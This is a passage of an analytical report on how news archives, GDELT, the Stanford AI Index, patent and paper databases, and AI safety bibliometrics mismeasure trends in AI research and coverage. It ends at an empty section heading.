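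News archives also grow. In *A Large-Scale, Automated Study of Language Surrounding Artificial Intelligence*, Toney (2021) counted articles containing "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in LexisNexis, a commercial news archive. She removed duplicates and low-quality sources, then compared the remaining articles with scientific abstracts that used the same terms.

| Year | AI news articles | News sources with such articles | Articles per source | Scientific abstracts |
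|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2,143 | 451 | 5 | 7,693 |
| 2015 | 10,345 | 932 | 11 | 13,432 |
| 2019 | 158,370 | 3,042 | 52 | 56,755 |

News articles increased 74-fold and abstracts about sevenfold. But the number of sources also rose nearly sevenfold, so the number of articles per source grew only about 11-fold. The 74-fold figure overstates the growth in attention if LexisNexis added publications, while the 11-fold figure understates it if existing publications began to cover AI for the first time. Counting articles from a fixed list of sources would separate these two explanations.

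Trackers that link news to research papers have the same problem. *Slow, slow, quick, quick, slow* (2023) found that the share of papers with at least one news mention grew, but the tracking service had improved its news collection during the study. Among papers compared after that improvement, coverage had not generally increased.

Dividing the number of AI articles by the total number a newspaper published avoids most of these difficulties. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) does this for the *Wall Street Journal* and finds that articles related to the risks of AI rose from 0.31% of the newspaper's articles in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, with the sharpest rise after 2022. This result covers only one business newspaper, and outlets can differ a great deal. *The AI doctor will see you now*, a study of AI in medicine, found that the *Guardian* led coverage from 2000 to 2009,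 while the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Daily Telegraph* contributed most to a surge after 2015.

Some outlets are missing from a corpus because the analyst can't access them. Xian and colleagues' university subscription did not include full access to the database of major American dailies, so they found those articles through other collections. Klimin (2026) reports in *ReGKG-2025* that the *New York Times* archive service provides descriptions of past articles but not the text, and that one commercial provider charged about $1,300 a month for access to ten years of news. An analyst can at least measure the gaps. Kwak and colleagues checked their collection against the *New York Times*' own list and found that the collection held 99.38% of the articles overall and 95.38% in the lowest month.

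English-only samples miss opposite trends in other languages. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* examined 1,466 news items and found that coverage moved from concern to optimism after ChatGPT's release, while several English-language studies were reporting growing criticism. Two outlets supplied about 55% of the items, so the result may mainly reflect their coverage.

Companies influence the timing of coverage as well as its tone. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, writes that industry sources tend to lead reporting on AI. In Xian and colleagues' data, articles on companies' technology jumped in the two weeks after Google announced its chatbot Bard and Microsoft relaunched its search engine Bing, both in early February 2023. News volume therefore partly tracks product launches.

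Ambiguous search terms are another source of error. Piper and Pearman's search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" returned 48,201 articles, including some about Air India, but only 8,924 were mainly about AI. Xian and colleagues' search included the name of Google's language model PaLM, which brought in articles about palms.

Journalists have also gradually applied the term "AI" to more things. *Reframing Datafication* (Paganoni and Becerra, 2026) describes how "big data" declined in English and Spanish news between 2019 and 2024 as "AI" rose. If a bank's software was called "big data" in 2015 and is called "AI" today, the count of AI articles rises although the software is the same. An analyst can check for this by charting the older terms too. If "AI" rises by about as much as "big data" falls, most of the growth is relabelling.

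Differences in vocabulary also complicate comparisons between news and research. In Toney's 2019 data, news articles used "artificial intelligence" almost twice as often as "machine learning", while scientific abstracts used "machine learning" more than twice as often as "artificial intelligence". A search for only one of these terms would favour either news or abstracts.

AI-written articles now add to the volume of news too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran an AI detector on more than 185,000 articles from the summer of 2025. The detector labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, with higher rates at smaller newspapers. If AI makes articles cheaper to produce, their number can rise without any increase in reporting or readers' interest.

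### How GDELT works and where it errs

Many researchers avoid the cost of commercial archives by using GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone. It monitors web, print and broadcast news in more than 100 languages and publishes new files every 15 minutes. One part codes events, such as protests or negotiations, using a standard scheme for political events. According to *A Dynamic Embedding Model of the Media Landscape* (2019), each event gets its own identifier, so analysts can find all the outlets that covered it. Another part, the Global Knowledge Graph, lists the people, organisations, places and themes in each article and scores its tone.

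GDELT keeps these labels and a link to each article, but not the text. A researcher who doubts a label has to open the link, which often no longer works. Klimin (2026), in *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*, tried 577,221 links from 2020 to 2025 and got usable English text for 34% of them, ranging from 27% for 2020 to 43% for 2025.

GDELT's software is not public either, so Klimin wrote a program to imitate it. He approximated the tone score with a simple formula:

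tone = 100 × (positive words − negative words) / all words

A 500-word article with 10 positive and 20 negative words would score −2. Klimin's scores differed from GDELT's by 1.79 points on average, nearly the size of the score in this example. Some of the difference comes from web pages that changed after GDELT read them, but the average difference was still 1.47 points for articles whose title and length matched. Counting words is also a crude way to measure attitudes to AI, because a story about software that detects fraud and disease will contain many negative words.

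Klimin reviews earlier tests of GDELT's accuracy. One found that the event records were about 55% accurate across the main fields and that about 20% of records were redundant. Those figures don't apply to the Knowledge Graph, but a check of 100 articles there found that the software tended to assign themes even to articles that had none. A count of articles by theme is therefore probably too high, and the error could change as the mix of sources changes.

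Analysts who use different collections of world news may be counting articles from largely different websites, some of which are not news outlets. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) examined these two free collections for the first half of 2023. GDELT held 96 million articles and Common Crawl News 104 million, but they shared only 5.4% of their websites. Only 36% of GDELT's articles were in English. Common Crawl News included more than 92,000 pages from the shoe company Nike.

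Klimin found that GDELT's Knowledge Graph is also missing 1,665 consecutive 15-minute files between 14 June and 2 July 2025. More than half of June is absent, so a monthly count of AI articles would show a false collapse. The share of articles about AI should be much less affected, because articles on other subjects are missing too. Klimin used web archives to rebuild 281,620 records, about 14% of the estimated total, but warns that they are not suitable for full counts.

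### Does news lead research or follow it?

Massri (2021) followed AI concepts through papers, patents, news, code and job adverts in a student thesis, *Tracking Innovations and Technologies in Artificial Intelligence*. In the typical order Massri describes, an idea appears in research, companies patent it and attract investment, and the media write about it later. General newspapers, for example, were late to cover the transformer. But news coverage could also come first and draw researchers to a subject.

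In *Correlations between the selection of topics by news media and scientific journals*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Koppers and Lehmkuhl (2023) tested whether news coverage is related to later research in science generally, mostly biomedicine. They took 983 papers that at least 100 online news outlets had mentioned and used a database's "similar articles" function to find papers on the same topics. They then compared the number of similar papers published in the two years before and the two years after each paper, adjusting for the growth of the database. In 59% of cases, more similar papers appeared afterwards. If coverage and later research were unrelated, the figure should be near 50%.

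The link is real but weak, and it doesn't show that news coverage caused the extra papers. Journalists and researchers may recognise the same promising topics. Papers take about a year on average from submission to publication, so many of the later ones must have been under way before the coverage began. The matching was also rough. When the team checked two topics by hand, only about half of the "similar" papers were about the same subject.

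The closest test for AI uses patents and Google searches instead of papers and news. In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) trained models on monthly American data from 2014 to 2022 and tested their forecasts on 2023. Adding earlier patent counts and the time of year reduced the error in forecasts of searches slightly, from 0.320 to 0.295. Adding searches made forecasts of patents worse. Rafe and Das conclude that patents influence public interest, but not the reverse.

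The dates make that conclusion doubtful. American patent applications usually stay secret for 18 months, so most of those inspired by the excitement over ChatGPT were still unpublished when the data ended in December 2023. The study therefore could not have detected the most likely case of public attention leading to inventions.

Searches are not a reliable substitute for news either. *What We Read, What We Search* (2018) compared how much attention countries get in each other's news and searches. Among 37,056 pairs of countries, searches helped predict later news in 5,817, and news helped predict later searches in 2,594.

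None of these studies compares AI news with AI papers. Toney's figures can't show which rose first, because they cover only three years, spaced four years apart. A proper test would need AI's monthly share of articles in a fixed list of news outlets and of papers in a fixed list of journals or conferences. It would also have to compare changes from month to month, since two series that both rise steadily will correlate at almost any lag. ChatGPT's release would still complicate the test, because it set off a surge in news within weeks and in papers within months. News would therefore appear to lead research even if it had no effect on it.

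## Can counts from different years be compared?

Analysts often build a long series by taking each year's total from the report published soon afterwards. The series is reliable only if every report used the same database and the same definition of AI. The AI Index, Stanford HAI's annual survey and a widely quoted source of such totals, has changed both.

### Three totals for the same year

The table shows how many AI publications Stanford HAI counted for selected years in five successive editions of its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report*. The figures for the 2022 edition come from a summary in Popular Science, and the next three columns come from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports. An asterisk marks a total calculated from the following year's total and growth rate.

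| Year counted | 2022 edition | 2023 edition | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 162,444 | 200,000 | 88,000 | – | – |
| 2013 | – | – | – | 102,000 | 102,000 |
| 2021 | 334,497 | 496,010 | 239,700* | – | – |
| 2022 | – | – | 242,290 | 202,800* | – |
| 2023 | – | – | – | 242,740 | 242,600* |
| 2024 | – | – | – | – | 257,890 |

The newest totals from each edition since 2023 are, in order, 496,010, 242,290, 242,740 and 257,890. Plotted together, they would show AI research output halving in 2022 and staying flat in 2023. Within single editions, though, output grew by 1.1% in 2022 and by 19.7% in 2023, so the near match between the two totals of about 242,000 is a coincidence.

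Chinese-language papers probably account for much of the rise from 334,497 to 496,010. For the 2023 edition, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) merged several databases, including the Chinese collection CNKI, and used Chinese keywords for the first time to find AI papers. A year later, CSET dropped CNKI and another large database, Dimensions. It added OpenAlex, The Lens and Semantic Scholar, and replaced the software it used to identify AI papers.

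Stanford HAI's 2024 AI Index gives a total for 2021 that is 52% lower than the one in the previous edition, yet Stanford HAI told readers that the figures "differ slightly" from the previous year's. The main text of the 2024 edition still says the count covers publications in English and Chinese, while the appendix describes an English-language set.

For the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI counted the papers itself by running the CSO Classifier on those that OpenAlex labels as computer science. That restriction leaves out AI work in fields such as the social sciences, and the total for 2022 fell by another 16%. Because the database and the classifier changed together each time, the published figures can't show how much each contributed to the change in the total.

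The editions differ less in long-run growth than in their totals. Between 2010 and 2021, publications grew by about 6.8% a year in the 2022 edition, 8.6% in the 2023 edition and 9.5% in the 2024 edition. The number of publications more than doubled in all three editions, even though the highest total for 2021 is twice the lowest.

### Document types and topics

Some categories changed far more between editions than the total did. For 2021, the 2023 edition has 85,094 conference papers and the 2024 edition has 31,629. The 2023 edition shows conference papers peaking in 2019 and falling 20.4% by 2021, but the 2024 edition shows them rising 39% in 2021 and another 30% in 2022.

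The count of AI theses fell from 29,880 for 2021 in the 2023 edition to about 700 for 2022 in the next edition. A stricter classifier is unlikely to have removed 98% of them. The loss of CNKI, a database that holds many Chinese theses, is a better explanation, so neither figure is a usable estimate of how many AI theses students write.

Topics are just as unstable:

| Year counted | Edition | Machine learning papers | Pattern recognition papers | Topics per paper |
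|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2023 | 42,550 | 59,360 | One |
| 2022 | 2024 | 72,230 | 19,840 | One, from new software |
| 2023 | 2025 | 183,780 | 62,900 | Several |
| 2024 | 2026 | 195,890 | 59,050 | Several |

In the table, the number of pattern recognition papers falls by two-thirds in 2022 and triples in 2023. Both changes come from how CSET and Stanford HAI assigned topics.

Percentages can mislead even when the method stays the same. Stanford HAI reported that machine learning made up 75.7% of AI publications in 2023 and gave 37% for 2024. The 75.7% is a share of papers, while the 37% matches a share of all topic labels, and many papers have several labels. Dividing the 2024 machine learning count by the number of papers gives 76.0%, almost the same as the year before.

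### Patents

The 2023 edition has no patent section. The 2024 edition uses CSET's data, and the next two use Stanford HAI's own count from PATSTAT, the European Patent Office's database. The table shows the number of AI patents granted, and the asterisks mean the same as before.

| Year counted | 2024 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 2,000* | 3,833 | 3,866 |
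| 2022 | 62,264 | 94,500* | – |
| 2023 | – | 122,511 | 121,200* |
| 2024 | – | – | 131,121 |

The patent total for 2022 is 52% higher in the 2025 edition than in the earlier one. Comparing the earlier edition's 62,264 for 2022 with the 2025 edition's 122,511 for 2023 would suggest that patenting nearly doubled in a year, but the 2025 edition's own series grew by 29.6%.

Part of the difference comes from the search. Both teams combined keywords with classification codes, but Stanford HAI built a new keyword list and used machine translation for texts not in English. Dates probably matter too. One passage in the 2024 edition's appendix gives the first publication as CSET's date for each patent family, but a footnote gives the first filing. Either date usually comes before the grant, so a family first published in 2022 but granted in 2024 would have been missing from the 2022 total when CSET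 compiled it in 2023.

Stanford HAI reported that the share of AI patent filings without a grant rose from 42.2% in 2015 to 67.4% in 2022, and called this a marked shift in approvals. But patent offices had seven more years to decide on the 2015 applications than on the 2022 ones, so much of the rise may disappear as they work through the newer filings.

National shares also differ between editions. Popular Science, citing the 2022 edition, reports that most AI patents granted in 2021 were American. In the 2024 edition, the United States had 20.9% of the 2022 grants and China had 61.1%. The US share is very unlikely to have fallen that far in a year. CSET used to date each patent family by its most recent publication, and the change from that method may explain some of the difference.

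### Code and AI models

GitHub's count of AI projects for 2023 rose from 1.8 million in the 2024 edition to about 3.1 million in the 2025 edition, after GitHub widened the range of topics it looks for. Country shares for 2024 and 2025 are not directly comparable either. The 2024 shares cover all projects, while the 2025 shares, from the next edition, cover only those with ten or more stars, and GitHub also changed how it locates Chinese developers. Between those two editions, India's share fell from 19.9% to 5.2% and China's rose from 2.1% to 11.0%. India's cumulative stars also fell, from 4.06 million to 2.50 million, which would be very unlikely if both totals covered the same set of projects.

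The research group Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list of notable AI models, so the counts for recent years are incomplete. Using this list, Stanford HAI reported 105 models for 2023 and 61 for 2024, a fall of 42%, and suggested that larger training runs and the difficulty of finding new approaches might explain the drop. A year later, it reported 119 for 2023 and 98 for 2024, a fall of only 18%.

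The 2026 edition's count of 95 models for 2025 is therefore likely to grow, and the small fall from 98 may turn into a rise. The count has already changed within that edition. The downloadable chapter, based on a list from 12 February 2026, gives the United States 50 models and China 30, but the web version, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), gives 59 and 35.

### Databases that closed or changed

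When a database's owner shuts it down, any series that depends on it must stop or change its method. Microsoft Academic Graph, a free index of papers, was a main source for Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) and one of CSET's sources for the 2023 edition. Microsoft retired it at the end of 2021, and OpenAlex took over much of its data and its role. Papers With Code, a site that linked AI papers to their software and test results, was among CSET's sources for the 2023 and 2024 editions. Its owner, Meta, closed it in July 2025.

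On 4 November 2025, OpenAlex announced a complete rewrite (Priem, 2025, *Data Version 2 ("Walden") is now default for OpenAlex*) and kept the old version online only until the end of the month. The new version added 190 million records, including datasets and software (OpenAlex, 2025). Its first full copy held 463 million works (Meyer, 2025, *Walden snapshot available*), compared with the "over 260 million" publications that Stanford HAI had given earlier that year. Counting every record would make this expansion of the database look like a boom in research.

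The effect on ordinary papers was much smaller. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared journal articles from 2018 to 2024 in copies of the database from September 2025 and February 2026. The number of articles changed only slightly, but the new version recorded more references and classified far more articles as "diamond" open access (free for authors and readers). OpenAlex issued further updates on 15 January, 3 February and 25 February 2026, so two downloads a few weeks apart may also differ.

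Counts for past years can change depending on when the query is run. In *changing counts of papers linked to institutions?*, a thread on OpenAlex's user forum, someone ran the same query three times for papers from the Technical University of Munich in 2020. For one journal, it returned 13 papers in June 2025, 14 in early November and 13 again on 10 November. The difference is only one paper, but counts this small are common in studies of single departments or narrow topics.

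Missing affiliations distort comparisons between years much more. An affiliation is the university or company that an author gives as an address, and OpenAlex uses it to assign papers to countries. The share of AI publications without a country was 20.7% for 2023 in the 2025 edition and 39.3% for 2024 in the 2026 edition. Over the same period, China's share fell from 23.2% to 17.8% and the American share from 9.2% to 7.3%. But among publications with a known country, China had 29.2% in both years, and the United States rose slightly from 11.6% to 12.0%. The missing data could therefore explain both declines entirely.

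That correction assumes that papers without a country resemble the others, but they may not. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, analysed more than 13 million articles from large commercial publishers and concluded that the publishers had probably not sent enough affiliation data to Crossref, the agency that registers papers' identifiers. Elsevier, the largest publisher, stood out, and the rewrite of OpenAlex also seems to have caused some technical problems. If researchers in one country publish more often with Elsevier, the count will miss more of that country's papers.

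The breakdown by type of institution also looks suspicious. Universities' share of AI publications fell only from 85.9% in 2013 to 84.9% in 2023, but the 2026 edition gives 68.1% for 2024. The share from government institutions rose from 4.9% to 12.4%. Both editions leave out papers with unknown affiliations. A change in which affiliations OpenAlex records, or how it classifies them, is a more plausible explanation than a sudden move away from universities.

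A repository can also change what it accepts. On 31 October 2025, the preprint site arXiv announced that its computer science section would take review articles and position papers only if a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. arXiv explained that generative AI had made such papers quick to write and that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. If the rule kept out 500 papers a month, arXiv would lose 6,000 a year, about 2% of Stanford HAI's total for 2024. Total counts would barely change, but a chart of survey papers on arXiv could show a collapse.

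### Prose written with language models

Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, researchers have used language models to draft and polish their papers, so the frequency of a word can change even when the research does not. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* by comparing how often each word appeared in 2024 with the frequency predicted from its trend in 2021 and 2022. They used more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024.

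Suppose a word appears in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022. Continuing that trend gives 1.6% for 2024. If the word appears in 4.6%, the excess is three percentage points. Kobak and colleagues found large excesses for style words such as "delves" and "crucial", whereas the pandemic had mostly increased the use of words about its subject, such as "coronavirus". They then grouped style words and measured the excess share of abstracts that contained at least one.

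They concluded that researchers had used language models on at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts, and on at least about 40% in some groups of papers. The true shares could be higher, because a model can rewrite an abstract without adding any of the chosen words. The method also assumes that nothing else made those words popular so quickly, which is reasonable for dozens of unrelated style words but would be risky for one.

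Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a different method in *Mapping the Increasing Use of LLMs in Scientific Papers*. They treated the papers as a mixture of human sentences and sentences that a model had written or substantially changed:

observed frequency = (1 − α) × human frequency + α × model frequency

α is the share of sentences that a model had modified. If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 6% of model sentences and 2% of the sentences in a new set of papers, α is (2 − 1) / (6 − 1), or 20%. The team estimated α from many words, using papers from before ChatGPT for the human frequencies and model-generated text for the model frequencies.

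Across about 950,000 papers up to February 2024, the estimate reached 17.5% in computer science and 4.9% in mathematics. An extended version, *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025), estimated up to 22% in computer science by September 2024. That figure can't be compared directly with Kobak and colleagues' 13.5%, which is a share of abstracts in a different field. The mixture estimate also depends on the model that produced the comparison text, so it could be too low if newer models write in a different style.

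The most obvious danger for trend lines is mistaking writing style for a topic. Burst detection could flag "crucial" as a rising subject, and a topic model might group papers by their polished style. Removing known style words helps, but the list goes out of date. Geng and Trotta (2025) found in *Human-LLM Coevolution* that "delve" became less common in arXiv abstracts soon after people began pointing it out as a sign of ChatGPT in early 2024, while "significant" kept rising. An analyst who tracked only "delve" could have wrongly concluded that researchers were using language models less.

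Language models could also distort counts of AI research, because a model may describe a method in more standard terms than the author would have used. A keyword search would then find papers of a kind it used to miss. Such rewording could help explain the more standard wording that Castro-Torres and colleagues suspect in recent abstracts.

Language models also seem to raise the number of papers. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Scientific production in the era of large language models* that researchers posted about a third more papers on arXiv, and over 50% more on two other preprint sites, after they appeared to start using the models. The models may not have caused the whole increase, since researchers may have started using them just as they had more work to publish. Use appears to be especially high in computer science, so the extra papers may raise AI's share of all research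 as well as its total.

None of these percentages applies to patents or theses. Patent lawyers follow drafting conventions, and most applications written after ChatGPT's release were not public until mid-2024 or later. Translation is another obstacle. Stanford HAI translated foreign patent texts with Google Translate and a model from Meta, so an excess of certain words in its data could come from the software instead of the applicant. Analysts would do better to test patents in their original languages.

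Theses are easier to test because catalogues have abstracts from long before 2022. An analyst could apply Kobak and colleagues' method to a national catalogue, but should separate languages and degree levels. Students usually write the abstract last, and one who finished in 2024 may have written some chapters before ChatGPT existed, so an estimate from the abstract would be weak evidence about the rest of the thesis.

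### Making a series comparable

The simplest protection is a snapshot, a dated copy of the whole database. Meyer made the last copy of the old OpenAlex and the first copy of the new one available, so analysts can run the same query on both and see how much the rewrite changed each year's count. These copies matter more now that OpenAlex has taken down its tool for comparing the two versions. A snapshot also lets other people repeat a count, but it keeps old errors and lacks papers added later.

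An analyst with a suitable snapshot can apply one classifier to every year, which is called back-casting. Stanford HAI did this when it moved to OpenAlex and recounted from 2013, and its totals for 2013 and 2023 barely changed in the next edition. The analyst also needs to use one version of the classifier's topic list. The list Stanford HAI used for the 2025 edition had gained more than 150 AI topics that January. As with Duede and colleagues' keywords, a list full of recent topics could exaggerate growth.

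If the old data are gone, growth rates are safer to compare than totals. Linking the yearly growth rates from the last three editions, with 2021 set to 100, gives 101 for 2022, 121 for 2023 and 129 for 2024. This series avoids the false halving but keeps each edition's errors. Stanford HAI warned that publication data were still arriving late, so the 1.1% rise for 2022 may be too low.

Analysts can also publish counts under several definitions side by side, as Hötte and colleagues did with four ways of finding AI patents. For papers, they could plot one line for English-language computer science, another for all fields, and a third that includes Chinese-language papers. Each line should be labeled with its database date and classifier version. When either changes, the old and new counts should overlap by at least one year.

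## How well do these records capture AI safety research?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm. It is harder to count than AI research as a whole because the field is small, it has no main journal and its vocabulary keeps changing. Researchers also publish much of it on company websites and online forums, which databases of papers mostly leave out.

### Safety's share of AI papers

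The most widely quoted estimates of AI safety research come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's CSET. ETO defines the field broadly, as research that helps AI systems do their job with few harmful side effects once people use them. This includes work on robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs), explainability, bias and alignment (trying to make AI systems follow human values and intentions).

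To build the classifier, ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as safety research or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of them and agreed with the first label only 75% of the time. The team then wrote 83 simple rules, mostly based on keywords or publication dates, to give rough labels to these articles and 15,000 others, and trained a model on those labels. ETO's *Documentation* reports that the model has a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%.

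At those rates, the total would be about 9% too high. The real excess is probably larger, because the published scores imply that about 30% of the test articles were about safety, roughly ten times the share among all AI articles. If the classifier wrongly selected just 1% of the other 1.8 million AI articles, it would add about 18,000 mistakes, nearly a third of ETO's current total. The date-based rules could also have produced some of the growth that the labels show.

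ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (2024) estimated about 30,000 safety articles for 2017–2022, or 2% of AI research. A year later, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated about 45,000 for 2018–2023. Safety articles grew by 312% over that period, but their share was still about 2% because AI research as a whole also grew.

The newest figures in ETO's *Research Almanac*, last updated on 11 August 2026, cover 2019–2024. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles. The same calculation for ETO's page on all AI research gives about 1.8 million articles, so safety now makes up roughly 3% of AI research.

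These editions are not fully comparable. The share of safety articles with American authors was 40% in the first edition, 30% in the second and 21% in the third. The second edition's figures imply about 13,500 American articles. The third has fewer, even though it dropped 2018 and added 2024, when American output was much higher. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* describes changes to the data on authors' affiliations. These changes may explain the fall.

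Comparing safety with all AI research in the same country and edition avoids some of this problem. Safety makes up about 4.5% of AI articles with American authors and 1.5% of those with Chinese authors. The Chinese share is less certain because the Almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract.

### What counts as safety

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, defined safety research much more narrowly. They used a language model to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract, all published between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A paper counted as safety research if it dealt with aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. The model classified work on fairness and privacy as ethics, and put general work on robustness and explanation in a separate class for reliability.

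Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers, at 6.0%. The table uses the counts for all six years to show how the share changes as the definition of safety widens.

| What counts as safety | Papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Only control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, and biological risk | 28 | 0.04% |
| Silva and Oduro's definition without interpretability | 1,421 | 2.1% |
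| Silva and Oduro's definition | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| The same, plus fairness and discrimination | 3,960 | 5.7% |
| The same, plus privacy and surveillance | 4,936 | 7.1% |
| The same, plus all other AI ethics | 6,408 | 9.2% |

ETO's definition includes bias, robustness and explainability but leaves out most privacy research, so it does not fit any one row. It also tends to leave out research agendas, policy papers and articles that mainly reframe a problem, so it probably misses much of the theoretical work on alignment.

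Research on self-driving cars is another borderline case. A paper on stopping a driverless car from hitting pedestrians would probably count as safety research under ETO's definition, but would probably fall under reliability in Silva and Oduro's. The car-parts maker Bosch ranks eighth among companies on ETO's safety page, ahead of Nvidia. ETO's separate page for autonomy, which covers self-driving and related subjects, lists about 23,000 articles for 2019–2024. Adding or removing a quarter of them would change ETO's safety total by about 10%.

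Other teams have used keywords to decide which papers count as safety research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. Safety papers therefore make up 2.8% of all the papers searched, or 3.4% if the mixed papers are included. Among authors with at least two papers, more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field, so a definition that excludes ethics leaves out a largely separate group of researchers.

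Keywords are especially unreliable here because "alignment" has several meanings, including lining up two images. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), annotators read 790 candidate papers from the main archive of language-processing research and found that 497 (63%) focused on alignment in the relevant sense.

The definition of AI safety also affects measured growth. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 forum post, used a language model and a narrow definition to classify 55,794 papers from three leading machine learning conferences. Safety papers rose elevenfold in four years, from nine in 2019 to 101 in 2023, while ETO's count rose about fourfold in five. Like keyword lists, narrow definitions may miss older work, but the recent rise is too large for vocabulary alone to explain. The post counts 999 safety papers for 2026, or 8.3% of accepted papers,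 even without NeurIPS, the last of the three conferences each year.

### Forum posts and preprints

For *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) collected blogs, newsletters, wikis and interview transcripts as well as papers and books. Their main analysis covered only 707 arXiv papers and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a curated discussion site. Posts made up three-quarters of these documents, and a database of papers would have missed nearly all of the posts.

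The team turned each title and abstract into an embedding, using the opening paragraphs when a post had no abstract. They then sorted the embeddings into five clusters and named them after reading the most common words and the most prolific authors:

| Cluster | Subject | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Basic concepts and theory | 988 |
| Value alignment | Working out what people want and keeping AI from acting against it | 670 |
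| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 |
| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics of advanced AI | 383 |

The cluster sizes add up to 3,201, more than the 2,845 documents in the two sources, so they are only approximate. The team also acknowledges that its choice of five clusters was partly subjective.

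Work on foundations, values and governance appeared mostly on the forum, while applied work on agents and tools appeared mostly on arXiv. A count of papers alone would therefore make the field look more applied than it was. But forum posts are not equivalent to papers. Many are short, and a few people wrote a large share of those on foundations, including Stuart Armstrong, who wrote 154.

The number of arXiv papers in the corpus dropped sharply after 2019, while forum posts kept increasing. Kirchner and colleagues suspected a gap in their data, since they had started from a list made in 2020 and added later papers by hand. They trained a classifier to separate the alignment papers from other papers that those papers cited, then ran it on arXiv's main AI category. This added 4,621 papers, more than six times the original number, and the drop disappeared.

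This is good evidence that the drop was false, but the new total is much less reliable. The classifier would score an alignment paper above a paper that alignment researchers had only cited just 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so some of the 4,621 papers are probably not about alignment. The corpus also ends in early 2022, before the rapid growth of safety research at the main conferences.

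### What AI companies publish

OpenAI and Anthropic are two of the companies best known for safety research, but neither is among the ten companies with the most articles on ETO's safety page, where the tenth has only 76. This is partly because they publish much of their work on their own websites. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, so they collected them from the company's site for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*.

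Their study covers generative AI research from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It counts 1,178 safety and reliability papers out of 9,439, or 12.5%. The total may be wrong, because the separate figures for companies and universities add up to 8,261, exactly 1,178 fewer. This suggests that the study counted the safety papers twice, in which case the share would be 14.3%. Either share is at least four times ETO's, mainly because the study covers only generative AI research from leading institutions.

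Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They checked the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by hand and searched arXiv for safety terms in titles. They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, including 31 about improving human feedback in training and 19 about mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a model's internal parts do. None of the 80 was about risks from several AI systems interacting, or about controlling a model that might be working against its developers.

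The number of papers found depended heavily on the search. The first version of IAPS's survey, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, had only 61 papers because a coding error left some out. In a comment under Stein-Perlman's (2024) post *IAPS*, Arthur Conmy estimated that the corrected data still missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability. A title search can easily miss this work because papers on the inner workings of neural networks need not mention safety in their titles.

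Company blogs are also hard to compare. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. Anthropic's safety share appeared to fall steadily, but a reader pointed out that the company publishes many safety posts on a separate site that Finke had not collected. Another reader noted that DeepMind publishes a lot of work on science, which lowers its safety share but doesn't show how it divides its effort on language models.

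### Patents, theses, code and news

The closest figures for patents come from *A Systematic Literature Review of Human-Centered, Ethical, and Responsible AI* (2023), which compares 28 patents with 164 research papers. Explainability appeared in 46% of the patents and 25% of the papers, while governance appeared in 21% of the patents and 57% of the papers. Companies can patent a tool that explains a model's decisions and use it in a product, but they can't easily patent a proposal for regulation. The sample is small and its themes do not include alignment or catastrophic risk, so the comparison doesn't measure how much safety research reaches patents. ETO's data link papers to the patents that cite them, which could support a larger study.

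The main counts of theses, code and news do not report safety research separately. The Taulbee Survey, for example, puts new doctorates in AI and machine learning in one group. Thesis catalogues could show how many researchers are training in safety, but most students who chose the subject when the number of safety papers rose sharply in 2023 and 2024 will finish in 2027 or later.

The labels and libraries that GitHub uses to find AI projects don't reliably show whether a project is meant to make AI safer. An analyst could search for particular safety tools and count how many other projects depend on them to see whether developers use the research.

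News studies measure worry about AI rather than safety research, because an article about AI's risks can cover lawsuits, jobs or fraud without mentioning any research.

### Neglect or undercounting?

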